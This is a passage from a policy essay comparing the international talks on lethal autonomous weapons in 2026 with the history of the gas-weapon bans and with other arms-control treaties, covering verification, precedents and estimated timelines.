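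*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that researchers should work with governments on such problems. It compares military AI to germ weapons, which states banned without providing for inspections, and warns that agreements without credible verification may add little to security.

### National reviews and visible limits

Governments have so far preferred to check their own weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Stop Killer Robots reminded the experts of this duty in March 2026. Türkiye, which is not a party and so is not bound by the article, told the United Nations meeting in September that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

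The December draft would have extended reviews to any modification that significantly changed how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. An army would then have to review a weapon again after an important update, which could be expensive. Boulanin's *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* says that testing takes considerable money and technical skill, and recommends that states share their methods to cut costs. Australia has convened expert meetings on these reviews, and *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports on the third. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, written by a long-time supporter of a ban after the CCW's 2016 meeting, doubts that any military could afford to test a system that it keeps upgrading, and considers it impossible to retest one that keeps learning.

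Reviews can stop an army from fielding a weapon by mistake, but they give other states little reassurance. The December draft encouraged governments to share their review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. A government could therefore announce that a weapon had passed without showing anyone the tests. The CWC, by contrast, has both national authorities and an international body, the OPCW, to check compliance.

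Another approach is to limit things that outsiders can see. The December draft told states to restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon could carry out alone. The ICRC wants to allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because other targets can stop being military. In its example, a civilian bus carries soldiers for a time but has returned to civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it.

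A limit on target types can be checked with less secret information than a limit on software, because anyone can photograph a burnt-out bus. But the limit would apply only to autonomous weapons, so an army that hit a bus could claim that a pilot had chosen the target. If that were true, the attack might still be a war crime, but it would not breach the limit. Sealed records would let investigators test the army's claim, so the limit and the records would work better together.

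Limits on the area and duration of a search are harder to check from outside, because a commander sets them before launch and an investigator who finds a wreck does not know what they were. A treaty could limit the hardware instead. For example, a twenty-minute battery restricts how long and how far a drone can fly, and inspectors can measure the battery. Armies would resist such a rule because they also want range for their piloted drones.

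### Whether a ban needs inspectors

Sceptics argue that a rule nobody can check binds only honest states. A US government commission on AI, which Altmann quotes, called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", though it also recommended seeking ways to verify it. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* says that military planners do not want to restrict their options when "bad actors" face no restrictions, and that armed groups could assemble such weapons from civilian technology. Trabucco writes that efforts to ban a weapon usually collapse once it becomes central to military power.

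Supporters of a ban reply that several useful treaties have no inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann list three bans that states regularly respect: those on expanding bullets, blinding lasers, and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions require governments to report their stocks and consult about suspected breaches, while a monitoring project run by campaign groups does much of the checking. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) argues that a clear ban creates a stigma that can influence even states that have not joined it.

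The landmine treaty is the closest of these to a rule on autonomy. It bans mines that go off when a person steps on or approaches them, and permits mines that a soldier sets off by remote control. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people uses almost the same words, "presence, proximity or contact". So a ban can depend on whether a person makes the decision. With a mine, however, an inspector can usually see the difference, because it is a physical part such as a pressure plate or a tripwire.

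The other precedents are weaker. Expanding bullets and blinding lasers were never important to how armies fight, so armies gave up little by obeying the bans. Trabucco notes that many colonial powers also claimed that the bullet ban covered only wars between European nations. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* points out that investigators can prove the use of a laser or a mine fairly easily, but an army could disguise an autonomous attack.

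The Geneva Protocol had no inspectors either, but soldiers under a gas attack usually knew it at once and could tell their government, which could then threaten to retaliate. A truck crew attacked by a drone cannot tell whether a pilot is watching. Their government might never learn that the rule had been broken, or it might accuse an enemy that had obeyed it. The Washington experts of 1922 feared such false accusations over gas.

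A ban on autonomous weapons that target people might work better without inspectors than a broader ban would, because it is easier to state and a target profile recovered from a weapon could prove a breach. But an army whose drones already hunted tanks on their own could break the ban by loading a different target profile.

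## Which stage of the gas story do the autonomous weapons talks resemble?

An autonomous weapons ban without inspectors would have the same gap as every gas treaty before 1993. Those treaties differed considerably in other ways, and so did the conditions in which governments signed them. Compared on seven tests, the situation in December 2026 does not fully match any one stage of the gas story.

| Test | 1899 stage | 1915 stage | 1925 stage | 1993 stage | December 2026 |
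|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed text | Binding ban on some gas shells | The old ban, ignored; a 1922 treaty that never took effect | Binding ban on use | Binding ban on possession | Non-binding report |
| Large-scale use | None | By all the main armies | In several wars, mostly against enemies without gas | Syria; tear gas in Ukraine | Common for drones that steer themselves to a marked target; unproven for drones that choose targets |
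| Military value | Unknown | Useful, never decisive | Doubtful | Low for most armies | High for terminal guidance; unknown for choosing targets |
| Shared definition | Yes, but too narrow | Broad wording from the Versailles treaty | Broad; disputed for tear gas | General purpose criterion | Working description, disputed |
| Public stigma | Weak | Growing | Strong | Very strong | Wide unease, no notorious attack |
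| Checking body | None | None, outside Germany | None; UN investigations from the 1980s | OPCW | None |
| Great powers refusing | United States; Britain until 1907 | France, over submarines | Japan and the United States, until the 1970s | None | United States and Russia |

### How the present scores

In 1899 governments signed a binding promise not to use gas shells after one summer of talks. The parties to the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and have agreed on a nonbinding report and two more years of work. The lack of legal force may matter less than campaigners think. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed attempts to limit weapons from the crossbow to the nuclear missile and found that an agreement's legal status had little to do with its success. Armies broke the binding Hague rules, while the informal export controls on chemicals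 that Australia organised in 1985 have lasted. But members give up little by following those controls, and they would give up more by voluntarily limiting a weapon that wins battles.

Whether armies already use autonomous weapons on a large scale depends on the definition. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), common definitions include anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, and many loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target. The law professor Rebecca Crootof had such weapons in mind when she titled her 2015 article *The Killer Robots Are Here*. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, published the same year, used a different definition and described "fully autonomous weapons" as not yet existing. For drones that search an area and pick out vehicles or people, the public evidence is still a manufacturer's claim and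 some wrecks, so the scale of their use is unknown.

Captain Mahan pointed out at The Hague in 1899 that gas had no military record, whereas autonomy has a partial one. In Ukraine, software that steers a drone through the last stretch of its flight has made attacks several times more successful, but the figures do not cover software that also chooses the target.

Defining the weapon is a bigger problem than it was for gas. The delegates of 1899 knew what gas was, and later disputes were about borderline cases such as tear gas. Crootof complained in 2015 that nobody had offered lawyers a coherent definition of autonomy in weapons, and proposed her own. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposed yet another category, limited to lethal autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. Lena Trabucco, in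 her Hoover Institution essay, puts the lack of an agreed definition first among four obstacles to law, ahead of dual use, rivalry between the great powers and verification. The experts' description of September 2026 reduces this obstacle, though their chair called it only a working characterization.

Public feeling about autonomous weapons is closer to feeling about gas in 1899 than in the 1920s. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter against autonomous weapons in July 2015, and about 17,000 other people added their names. They objected to something they expected, as the delegates at The Hague did when they compared gas to poisoned drinking water. By the 1920s the public had met gassed veterans and could read Wilfred Owen's poem about a soldier who fails to get his mask on in time.

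The great powers are further from agreement now than at any stage of the gas story. In 1899 only the United States rejected the ban on its merits, and in 1922 all five of the main naval powers signed one. Today the United States and Russia both oppose binding rules, and China has not committed to any. China may well follow the other two. *Arms Control and Lethal Autonomy*, a study of six earlier weapons agreements by the American research organisation CNA, found that the three countries tended to make the same choice. All three signed five of the agreements and stayed out of the sixth, the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Six agreements are a small sample, but they give little reason to hope that China would join a treaty without the other two.

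### The case for 1899

Supporters of a treaty have mostly hoped to stop a weapon before armies have it, as the 1899 conference tried to do. Their opponents' argument resembles Mahan's. He thought nobody could vote sensibly on a shell that did not exist, and the United States now prefers voluntary practices partly because the technology is changing so fast.

The 1899 text also failed because the words "sole object" and "projectiles" left out whatever the drafters had not pictured, and that could easily happen again. The September 2026 description depends on whether an operator intervenes while a weapon identifies, selects and engages a target, so an army might escape it by leaving a soldier in nominal charge of one of those steps. Similarly, the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons covers only munitions "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, and governments have argued for decades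 about munitions that burn people as a side effect. Natalie Nunn, a legal consultant who recounts this dispute in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), wants rules based on what an autonomous weapon is allowed to do, whatever its maker calls it.

Scharre and Lamberth draw a different lesson from the same history, arguing that a rule made in advance should address what a weapon is for, because nobody can predict its technical details. But the "sole object" rule did address purpose, and it still left a loophole because a shell could have two purposes.

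One objection to the 1899 comparison is that governments have not banned autonomous weapons, so armies do not need loopholes in a text that does not bind them. The wording will start to matter if the experts produce a protocol in 2028.

### The case for 1915

On the battlefield, the resemblance to 1915 is stronger. Jamming now stops drones that depend on a pilot, much as trenches had stopped the armies of 1914. Each step that lets a drone operate without its radio link gives an immediate advantage, and no specific rule forbids the next step.

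Fear of the enemy's progress pushes in the same direction. Scharre and Lamberth think that Germany hurried to develop gas partly because it expected France to get there first. French tear gas grenades had barely worked, but American newspapers had reported that a French shell released poison gas, which later proved false. Claims about autonomous drones could have the same effect today whether or not they are accurate. In 2023, a Ukrainian company advertised a drone that could find its own targets, which gave Russian engineers a reason to hurry. Ukraine's military intelligence later gave Ukrainian engineers the same reason when it announced that a Russian drone could find its own targets.

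Nunn expects targeting software to be much harder to remove than minefields once armies get used to it. People can map and clear a minefield, but the software spreads through updates, training and arms purchases. If governments delay, she writes, "the battlefield will supply the default rules" (Lieber Institute).

All this suggests that autonomous weapons are on their way into general use. By 1918 gas shells were a large share of all the shells the main armies fired, and no public evidence suggests that weapons choosing their own targets have reached a share close to that. The current stage is more like the winter before Ypres, when armies had tried gas only in small trials of uncertain legality. Those early gas weapons failed, however, whereas terminal guidance already works.

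### The case for 1922

In January 1922 the gas experts at the Washington conference advised governments to protect cities from gas but leave armies free to use it on each other, partly because nobody could control its production. Much of this reasoning has returned in the autonomous weapons talks. The United States and Russia say that the ordinary law of war is enough for these weapons because it protects civilians whatever weapon is used. The September 2026 report is mainly about use. The processors and image-recognition software in autonomous weapons are ordinary commercial products, as chlorine was.

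Some officers in the 1920s also defended gas as a decent way to fight. Scharre and Lamberth recall that General Fries, the head of the American Chemical Warfare Service, called it "just as sportsman-like" as machine guns. Russia's delegate said in September that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. This claim may be stronger than the one for gas, which nobody could aim, because software might learn to aim better than a frightened soldier. Even *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, written by a long-time supporter of a ban, accepts that a machine can save the lives of the soldiers it replaces, though it adds that this may make it easier for governments to start wars.

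The comparison fails at what happened next. The American delegation overruled the experts within days, and the other four powers accepted a complete ban on use. It was peacetime, and the public knew what gas had done. In November 2026 the obstacle was the instructions from political leaders, because Moscow had reportedly not authorised its delegates to agree to negotiations.

### Which comparison fits best

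The talks most resemble the expert discussions of 1922. The participants know that part of the technology works, the strongest military powers want to keep it, and the main proposal everyone can agree on is to apply existing law to it. The weapons themselves are closer to where gas was in the winter of 1914, so diplomats are having the argument of 1922 before there is good evidence that autonomous weapons have been used on the scale that gas was from 1915 to 1918. The 1899 comparison suited the talks when they began in 2014 but has become less apt with each year of the war in Ukraine.

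The 1925 and 1993 stages can be ruled out with some confidence, because both began with a binding treaty and the autonomous weapons talks have not produced one. Of the other two, 1922 is perhaps twice as likely as 1915 to be the right comparison. That estimate depends on how armies are using these weapons, which they have reasons both to hide and to exaggerate.

Proof that one side had let its weapons choose their own targets in hundreds of attacks would make 1915 the closest parallel. That proof could come from captured control stations, a defecting engineer's records, or an army's own public claims. If the American or Russian government instead accepted a binding ban on weapons that target people, against its officers' advice, the parallel with 1922 would be nearly complete. Once a protocol was in force, the situation would then resemble that of 1925, or that of 1899 if armies had not yet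 used the banned weapons widely.

Supporters could also negotiate in a separate forum, which Løvold thinks they now must do and Nunn thinks may be necessary. Nunn points to landmines. The CCW could agree only to restrict them, so supporters of a ban negotiated their own treaty, which took effect in 1999. The gas story has no equivalent, since most of the great powers supported every gas treaty. A treaty negotiated this way can also lose support. In 2025, several European states announced or pursued plans to leave the landmine treaty.

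### Gas was easier to give up

Gas disappointed the armies that used it. Scharre and Lamberth put its death toll in the First World War at about 90,000, less than 1 per cent of all those killed, and judge that it had little effect on the outcome. They think the main difference between 1915 and 1939 is that nobody knew in 1915 whether gas would end the stalemate, while by 1939 both sides knew it would bring retaliation without winning the war.

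The lawyers Sean Watts and Crootof have separately studied which limits on weapons last. They disagree on some details, but both treat a weapon's effectiveness as perhaps the most important factor. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but the states that have them have kept them.

Autonomy may turn out to be much more useful than gas was. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* describes it as a feature that engineers can add to almost any weapon. Giving up gas meant losing one kind of shell, but a military that gave up all autonomy would lose its ship defences and its best answer to jamming, and would need more soldiers at the front.

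But usefulness has not always prevented a ban. Gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot straight, and most states still gave it up. Armies also sometimes misjudge a new weapon's value. Masks soon took away much of the advantage that chlorine had at Ypres, and soldiers may find equally cheap ways to fool targeting software. An army would lose much less under a narrow ban than by giving up autonomy altogether. The ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people, for example, would not affect the Phalanx gun, and it would restrict a drone that hunts tanks without abolishing it.

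Gas and autonomous weapons are more alike in one respect than sceptics allow, because critics have called both hard to control and predict. Human Rights Watch notes that governments objected to gas partly because nobody could control it once it was in the air. A 1969 report by the UN Secretary-General said that armies could control a gas attack only as far as they could predict the weather, and the General Assembly then described the effects of chemical and germ weapons as often "uncontrollable and unpredictable". The likeness has limits, because engineers may make software more predictable but cannot do the same to the weather. But software that keeps learning could become less predictable after an army has tested it.

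### "No gas" and "some gas"

The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Scharre and Lamberth quote, suggested another reason why armies held back from gas in the Second World War. Enemies who cannot negotiate can still settle on a limit if it is simple enough for each to guess that the other has chosen it too. "No gas" was simple enough, but a rule allowing some gas would have raised many questions, such as whether an army could use it only in defence or only against soldiers.

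Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans have generally held better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Central control also helped prevent gas use, because governments could keep gas in depots, where a junior officer was unlikely to start a gas war. Drones, however, are already with front-line units, and software updates can reach them there.

A simple rule of "no autonomy" would not work, because too many navies depend on weapons like the Phalanx. The approach under discussion in Geneva combines a few prohibitions with limits on targets, area and duration, so it looks more like "some gas" than "no gas". "No machines that hunt people" would be simpler and might work as a limit between enemies. But violations would be harder to recognize than under "no gas", because soldiers know when they have been gassed but may not know whether a drone had a pilot.

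### A weapon without a first day

The gas war began on 22 April 1915, when thousands of men saw the cloud at Ypres, but weapons are becoming autonomous one function at a time. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* gives the example of a four-legged robot that carries explosives to a point on a map. While it walks, the soldiers there leave and doctors open a makeshift hospital in their place. The robot has no advanced intelligence and makes no choices, but nobody checks the target before it explodes. A cruise missile has much the same defect. Saying when autonomous killing began therefore requires drawing a line somewhere among such cases.

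This could deprive campaigners of the event that a ban usually needs. Trabucco says governments can adapt the law now, find a middle way through policy, or wait for a first catastrophe. But the catastrophe might be hard to recognise, because if a drone killed a crowd of civilians, its owner could blame a pilot or a fault, and outsiders might not be able to disprove this.

The contrast is easy to overstate, though, because gas also arrived gradually. Ypres came to be seen as the start of gas warfare because earlier gas grenades and shells had not worked and because Allied governments publicised the attack. The shock did not lead quickly to a new rule either, as governments only signed the Geneva Protocol ten years later.

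The 1899 gas ban came before the disaster and still failed, which weakens Trabucco's conclusion that law must come first. She is more convincing when she credits the modern ban's success to inspectors and to near-universal condemnation, which took most of a century to build up around gas (Hoover Institution).

### Submarines

P. W. Singer, who writes about future wars, prefers the submarine as a precedent. At The Hague in 1899, Russia proposed banning submarines as well as gas shells, and the conference rejected the submarine ban. Many delegates thought submarines would only defend coasts.

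Submarines did have to obey the old rules of war at sea. A warship could sink an enemy warship without warning, but it had to stop a merchant ship, search it and see the crew to safety before sinking it. This was close to impossible for a submarine, which is easy to sink once it surfaces and has no room for another crew. German submarines mostly obeyed at first. But Britain had begun arming its merchant ships before the war, and told their captains they could treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone, and in May it sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them Americans.

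American protests won some restraint from Germany, which ordered its captains that August not to sink passenger ships without warning. Submarine attacks on merchant ships rose and fell until January 1917, when Germany dropped the limits. The United States entered the war three months later. A powerful neutral country had enforced a rule, imperfectly, for more than a year. No country could easily do that for autonomous weapons, because the United States is one of the governments resisting such a rule.

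Britain proposed abolishing submarines at the Washington conference, but France and others refused. The powers instead restated the old rules in 1922, 1930 and 1936. Hitler ordered his navy to obey them on the day Britain declared war in 1939, but abandoned them within weeks. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Singer asks, "what happens once submarines are no longer a new technology, and we're losing?" He expects promises about robots to be abandoned too. *Is arms control over emerging technologies just a peacetime luxury?*, an essay on the ICRC's law blog, replies that Singer leaves something out: Americans justified the December 1941 submarine order by Japan's attack without a declaration of war as well as by military need. New weapons also did not simply go from rejection to acceptance. For instance, an 1868 declaration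 had banned small incendiary projectiles, but in 1914 they proved very good at destroying observation balloons. German pilots then received written orders to fire them only at balloons. British and French pilots asked for similar papers because they feared execution if captured with such ammunition.

So a rule can bend without disappearing, which gives some hope for a limit that protects people and allows attacks on equipment. But the essay does not resolve the main problem with the submarine rules, which Scharre and Lamberth describe better than Singer does. Those rules failed because a submarine that followed them gave up its only advantage. Requiring a person to approve every strike at the last moment would create the same problem for a jammed drone, which would have to lose the target or break the rule. Limits that a commander can set before launch, such as a type of target and a search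 area, would avoid this problem, though they are also easier to stretch.

### The ban on bombing from balloons

The 1899 conference banned three new weapons: expanding bullets, gas shells, and projectiles dropped from balloons. Only the ban on expanding bullets kept the weapon off the battlefield. The balloon ban was limited to five years. The delegates worried that balloons would let armies bomb undefended towns, and did not know what else balloons might be used for.

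When the ban on balloons came up for renewal in 1907, aeroplanes had been flying for four years, and France and Germany refused to renew it. By 1911 the Michelin brothers were offering prizes to French pilots who could drop projectiles accurately, hoping to persuade the French government to invest in military aircraft. A German airship bombed Liège in the first weeks of the war. Scharre and Lamberth present this as disregard for the Hague rules, but Germany had not accepted the renewed ban.

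A temporary ban is easier to sign, and some governments that would never accept a permanent ban on autonomous weapons might accept a pause of a few years. The danger is that countries will leave when the ban comes up for renewal. The balloon ban came up for renewal just as the weapon was becoming useful, and the countries that expected to benefit most from the weapon dropped out.

Later efforts sought to regulate bombing instead. Draft rules from 1923 forbade bombing meant to terrorise civilians. They also forbade bombing a military target among civilians unless it was close to the fighting on land and important enough to justify the danger. Governments never adopted the draft. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany promised President Roosevelt that they would not bomb civilians in undefended cities. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, arguing that the city had defences. After German aircraft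 bombed London by mistake in August 1940, restraint between Britain and Germany also collapsed. Scharre and Lamberth blame the complexity of the rules, along with accident and anger. The "context-appropriate" human control in the December 2025 draft on autonomous weapons would leave at least as much to commanders' judgment.

### Blinding lasers

The most hopeful precedent comes from the CCW itself. In 1995 its parties adopted a protocol against lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used such weapons in war. *Precedent for Preemption* describes how the ICRC brought together officers, doctors and lawyers for four meetings between 1989 and 1991. The memory of gas also helped, because the ICRC ran a campaign with photographs of soldiers whom gas had blinded in the First World War.

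Lawyers at those meetings relied on the Martens Clause, which also dates from the 1899 conference. It protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Armies were probably persuaded more by the argument that the lasers would cost no more than a rifle and would spread quickly, so the advanced countries could expect to keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most. According to Human Rights Watch, this helped convince armies that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon than if everybody did.

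The same reasoning ought to apply to autonomous drones, which are cheap and already spreading. The 2015 open letter predicted that they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". But their low price also makes a ban harder to keep, because more countries have to obey it and armed groups can build the weapons too.

The protocol avoids the mistake of 1899 by covering lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", so states can't evade the ban by giving the weapon a second purpose. Armies may still use lasers to find ranges and aim weapons, even if those lasers sometimes blind people by accident.

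Crootof replied to Human Rights Watch within weeks, in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015). She drew on her own research and Watts's to list twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. For example, the weapon should be ineffective or replaceable, and outsiders should be able to identify violations. She found that blinding lasers met many of these conditions. Armies lost little by giving them up, because other lasers can dazzle an enemy temporarily. Autonomous weapons clearly met only one condition, an active campaign against them. She thought they had more in common with submarines, or with crossbows, which the Pope banned in 1139 and most European armies used anyway.

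Human Rights Watch had anticipated these differences and argued that they made a ban more urgent, because autonomous weapons could transform war and lasers could not. Crootof objected that this explained why people might want a ban but did not show that governments would accept one. Events in the eleven years since have mostly supported her view. The CCW still has no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and armies depend on autonomy more than they did then.

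Her twelve conditions look less discouraging for a narrower ban. If it covered only weapons that target people, its scope would be fairly clear, and armies could still attack soldiers with piloted drones. It would also have a legal precedent, since most countries have already banned landmines that a victim sets off. But violations would still be hard to identify, and soldiers may not see piloted drones as a real substitute when the pilot has lost the link.

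Nunn takes a similar view. She concludes from the CCW's record as a whole that early and precise bans work best, and she wants a ban on machines that select and attack people without meaningful human control, with rules for the rest. But the bans on gas shells and on bombing from balloons were also early, and the gas ban was fairly precise. The early bans that lasted covered weapons that armies could do without. If that is why they lasted, the prospects for a ban on these machines depend less on how soon governments act than on whether armies come to think they need them.

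Crootof pointed out that states had regulated nuclear weapons without giving them up, and she recommended a new framework convention on autonomous weapons, with separate protocols on matters such as accountability and the spread of the technology. According to Løvold, a "framework protocol" appeared in the draft at the November 2026 conference, but hardly anyone there seemed to know what it meant, and it was gone by the next morning.

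## How long might the gaps between stages be?

The last declared stockpile of chemical weapons was destroyed in July 2023, 124 years after the first gas ban in July 1899. The main events in that history came at very uneven intervals.

| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First ban to first large attack | July 1899 to April 1915 | 16 years |
| Large attack to use ban | April 1915 to June 1925 | 10 years |
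| Use ban to signing of the CWC | June 1925 to January 1993 | 68 years |
| Signing to entry into force | January 1993 to April 1997 | 4 years |
| Entry into force to end of declared stockpiles | April 1997 to July 2023 | 26 years |

The 68-year interval exaggerates how long the diplomacy took, because for about 41 of those years nobody was seriously negotiating a ban on possessing gas. Governments tried once before the Second World War, at the League of Nations disarmament conference, which opened in February 1932. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the conference broke up the next year. After 1945, governments focused mostly on nuclear weapons. American and Soviet plans for general disarmament in 1962 both covered chemical weapons, but neither was adopted. In August 1968, the disarmament committee in Geneva put gas on its agenda as a separate subject. *Evolution of the Norm against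 Chemical Weapons*, an online course, links the revival to the American use of chemicals in Vietnam.

That leaves about 27 years of negotiation, a little over two in the 1930s and a little over 24 after 1968. Published totals for the CWC talks differ, mostly because the counts start at different points. ADST, an American oral history project for diplomats, gives nearly 20 years, Sims gives 21, and *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994), a workshop talk, gives almost 25.

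Governments did little negotiating for much of that time. Until 1979, according to Bernauer, they discussed gas only in plenary meetings and informal consultations. In March 1980 the Committee on Disarmament (1980) set up a working group, but its task was only to "define, through substantive examination, issues to be dealt with in the negotiation". The group began drafting a treaty about four years later. The CWC took 13 years from the start of systematic work and nine from the start of drafting. The GGE on autonomous weapons has followed a similar course, and has only now been told to develop an instrument.

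### One history does not give a rate

The gas dates don't give a reliable timetable for autonomous weapons, because the result depends on which dates are matched. If December 2026 corresponds to January 1922, when the naval powers agreed on the Washington text, a binding use ban would come in 2030 and a possession ban with inspections in 2097. If it corresponds to the winter before Ypres, the use ban would come in about 2037. There is no good reason to trust either match.

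The history of gas gives only a very rough estimate of how long a use ban might take. Suppose that governments had the same chance of agreeing on a ban in every year after a first large attack. Gas provides one observation of the wait, which was ten years. From that single observation, the standard formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average wait of about 3 years to almost 400.

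The chance was not constant either. The sixteen-year gap before Ypres mostly reflects how long it took for a general European war to break out. The ten-year gap after it includes more than three years of fighting, and would have been seven years if France had ratified the Washington treaty.

### Treaties on other weapons

Three other treaties ban possession of a weapon and have well-documented histories. For each of them and the CWC, the table below gives the date of the first serious proposal and the date when the main obstacle went away. A proposal counts as serious if a government or an expert conference put forward limits on the weapon that other governments then discussed.

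| Treaty | First serious proposal | Main obstacle goes | Signature | Entry into force | Years from proposal to signature / to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | August 1968 | March 1971: the Soviet Union accepts a treaty on germs alone | April 1972 | March 1975 | 4 / 7 |
| Chemical weapons | August 1968 | August 1987: the Soviet Union accepts challenge inspections | January 1993 | April 1997 | 24 / 29 |
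| Landmines | 1973 | October 1996: Canada takes the talks out of the CCW | December 1997 | March 1999 | 24 / 26 |
| Cluster munitions | 1974 | February 2007: Norway takes the talks out of the CCW | December 2008 | August 2010 | 34 / 36 |

(Cluster munitions are bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives over a wide area.)

The length of a gap depends heavily on its starting date, which is debatable. The landmine treaty took 24 years counting from the expert meeting that the ICRC held in 1973, five years from the founding of the campaign for a ban in 1992, and fourteen months from Canada's invitation, which is the figure campaigners tend to quote.

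Governments waited between three and 33 years for the main obstacle to go, then signed a treaty within one to five years, so drafting was never the slow part. According to Bot Mutiny, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munition treaty, says that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. The cluster munition treaty took that long, from the first meeting in Oslo to the adoption of the text in Dublin in May 2008. Her figure only covers the time after governments have decided to write a treaty.

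The table also leaves out failures such as the 1923 draft rules on bombing, which governments have not adopted in 103 years. Any average of the table's figures would be too short, because the table includes only weapons that ended up with a treaty.

### How the landmine treaty left the consensus forum

The CCW's original 1980 rules on mines mainly restricted where armies could lay them. Campaigners wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, but a CCW review conference in 1996 could not agree on one. That October, Canadian foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy hosted a strategy meeting of 50 states in Ottawa and surprised them at the end by inviting every government to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty.

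Erickson's *Changing History?* describes how Canada, coordinating eight small states with the campaigners and the ICRC, helped the group keep control of the text. They dropped the consensus rule and refused the exceptions the United States wanted for its own security needs. The United States had also tried to move the talks to the Conference on Disarmament, where it could have had more influence. It and Russia attended only as observers, and China stayed away. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed.

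Supporters gained speed and a text without exceptions by leaving. Members may never use, make, hold or transfer anti-personnel mines, and they may not attach reservations, as governments did to the Geneva Protocol. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries have since finished destroying their stockpiles, which held more than 55 million mines. The number of states with land contaminated by these mines fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. Several powers that never joined also largely stopped using the weapon for years.

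The United States, Russia and China have not joined the mine ban treaty. For a long time this did not seem to matter much. Campaigners had brought in retired officers to argue that mines were unreliable and of little military value, and Erickson thinks this low value partly explains why the great powers did not work harder to stop the treaty. She also credits the unsettled years after the Cold War, when no single threat dominated and small states had more room to act.

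Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions after the CCW had again failed to agree on a mandate. The CCW continued its own talks but in 2011 failed to adopt even a weaker rule. Norway's group had to compromise more than Canada's had. Its treaty exempts some munitions with fewer than ten explosive parts, each of which must be heavy, able to disable itself and "designed to detect and engage a single target object". Even governments that were ready to defy the great powers therefore kept artillery shells that release submunitions to search for tanks by themselves, which many definitions would call autonomous weapons.

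### What the withdrawals show

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty between late December 2025 and 20 February 2026. All five border Russia, which has laid mines on a vast scale in Ukraine. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty until the war ends. Canada and the UN reply that the treaty does not permit this, and a member at war cannot leave until the fighting is over. Lithuania had already left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025.

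Supporters had worked for decades to get the mine ban, but a member that felt threatened could leave with only six months' notice, as the five governments did. Unlike Germany before Ypres, they left in peacetime and followed the rules, but the effect on soldiers and farmers may be the same if they lay mines again.

The treaty has not collapsed. It still has 162 members, the same number as in 2017, because new members have made up for those that left. The number hides a change in who belongs, though. The states that left were among those most likely to fight an army that uses mines, and a weapons ban matters most in such states. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, and blames this partly on new use and production. (Global Rift makes clear that the count includes other explosives left over from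 war.)

A treaty that leaves out the great powers can therefore work for a generation and then weaken quickly along the borders of a power that stayed out. That is one case in one region, and no country far from Russia has followed the five. But Russia also objected more than any other government to a mandate on autonomous weapons, and its neighbours would feel most exposed if they gave up such weapons.

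### The age of the autonomous weapons talks

Experts first met to discuss autonomous weapons in May 2014, twelve and a half years ago. The talks on gas had lasted that long by early 1981, and the CWC was still twelve years away. The germ weapons treaty, by contrast, was in force less than seven years after Britain first proposed it. So the autonomous weapons talks are not unusually slow for a subject on which a major power objects, but governments have not yet begun formally negotiating a treaty.

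In every row of the table, either the objecting power changed its mind or the other governments stopped needing its consent. The paths below depend on which of these happens, if either does. The chances are guesses for the end of 2032. The paths overlap because some governments could sign a treaty elsewhere after the CCW produces a voluntary text.

| Path | Rough dates | What it assumes | Rough chance by the end of 2032 |
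|---|---|---|---|
| Binding CCW protocol | Adoption 2028 to 2032; in force 2031 to 2035 | Russia and the United States both stop objecting | 1 in 10 |
| Non-binding CCW text | 2028 to 2031 | Both prefer guidelines to being blamed for failure | 1 in 2 |
| Treaty outside the CCW | Signature 2030 to 2032; in force 2031 to 2034 | Supporters wait for the 2028 result and then move almost as fast as Canada and Norway did | 3 in 10 |
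| No text until a disaster | 5 to 10 years after the disaster | Outsiders can tell that a weapon chose its own target | 1 in 4 |

#### A binding protocol after 2028

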